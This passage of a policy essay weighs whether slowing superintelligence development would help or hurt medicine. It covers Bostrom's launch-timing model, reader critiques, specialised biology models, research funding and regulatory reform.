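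Restricting the analysis to existing people greatly affects the best launch date. In an online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one reader recalculated the date for people who would give up 10 percent of their own life expectancy for the sake of future generations. If the risk is 20 percent and safety research reduces it by a tenth each year, the best wait is 8 months in Bostrom's model and 11 years in the reader's version. The longer wait reduces people's remaining life expectancy from 1,120 years to 1,008. Bostrom replied that he would not defend the restriction as the correct view, but wanted to see what follows from it as one part of a larger view.

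A commenter who writes as DaystarEld makes the criticism most relevant to bottlenecks. Bostrom says that a breakthrough against ageing without superintelligence would be a reason to wait much longer. For example, if people knew that the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90 percent within five years, he thinks it might make sense to launch superintelligence in 50 years. But he never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is, and his main tables keep life expectancy at 40 years until the launch.

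If today's tools and better institutions can extend lives, people lose less by waiting for superintelligence. Suppose they raised remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 60. By Bostrom's method, a year's wait would then be worthwhile if it cut a 20 percent risk by 1.3 percentage points instead of 2. But treatments found without superintelligence have to pass the same trials, so anyone who expects long lags should expect these treatments to be slow too. Drugs against ageing would probably take the longest to test.

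Bostrom suggested in the discussion that AI short of superintelligence might speed up longevity research, and he counts this as a reason to pause as late as possible. If a three-year slowdown began just before superintelligence, doctors would have much stronger models than they have today, so patients could lose much less than if it began now. But waiting for the last moment is dangerous if nobody can tell when that is.

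### Specialised models

In principle, a slowdown of frontier development would not affect specialised biology models. Javorsky thinks most of the useful work comes from these models anyway. Her examples are models that predict whether a drug will be toxic, design molecules, or help surgeons see whether they have removed a whole tumour. She says small companies and universities build them from carefully chosen data. Aguirre expects that if governments limited the size of general models, companies would put more effort into small, specialised ones.

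That may well happen, but the two kinds of AI are more connected than this suggests. Google DeepMind, which made AlphaFold, also trains frontier models. If general AI became less profitable, Google might move researchers into biology, or it might have less money to spend on biology. Scientists also use general models to write code and plan experiments that involve specialised models, so a slowdown would hold back part of their work even if no rule mentioned biology.

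Rules could also reach further than intended. A limit on computing power might apply to a large biology model as well as to a chatbot. Bostrom warns that badly designed regulation could delay useful applications without reducing the real dangers. Some biology models might help people make biological weapons, so governments may not want to exempt all of them.

### Money for laboratories

Javorsky thinks the race to superintelligence already harms medicine by drawing money away from it. She expects private investors to spend $540 billion on AI in 2026, and compares this with the US National Cancer Institute's 2025 budget of $7.2 billion. In the interview, she says venture funding for biotechnology is at a ten-year low.

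If 1 percent of that AI spending went to the National Cancer Institute, the institute's budget would rise by 75 percent. But a slowdown wouldn't send the money there. Investors put money into AI because they expect it to earn profits across the economy, and if they lost interest they could buy property or government bonds instead. The institute gets its budget from Congress, which could raise it now. Biotechnology companies compete with AI companies for venture capital, so some would probably benefit from a slowdown. Others might suffer, since companies like Isomorphic raise money partly because investors are excited about AI. A slowdown that caused a recession, another of the dangers on Bostrom's list, would hurt nearly all of them.

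Even with the same funding available, laboratories might also invest less if they expected better AI to arrive later. A company that expects much better AI in two years has a reason to build robots and collect data now, so that it can use the AI when it arrives. If the AI were five years away, the company might put this off, and the delay in AI would delay other steps too. But some companies may be waiting to see what the next model can do before they commit to a drug or a laboratory, and a slowdown would give them a reason to stop waiting.

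### Reform

Javorsky worries that the promise of a future cure encourages people to put off changes that would help patients now. If she is right, a slowdown might make governments take trials, data and payment more seriously. But it would also reduce the pressure that AI-designed drugs put on the FDA to modernise.

Recent reforms don't strongly support either prediction. The academics behind the bone density surrogate, for example, needed staff, data and the patience to negotiate with companies and regulators. A slowdown would give such people more time before the next wave of drugs, but it wouldn't give them staff, data or patience.

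A government could pay for more staff and data while it slowed AI, and some of the drugs would then reach patients sooner. But it could also pay for the same staff and data without slowing AI, so the lives that such reforms save count in favour of a slowdown only if the government would not have made the reforms without the slowdown.
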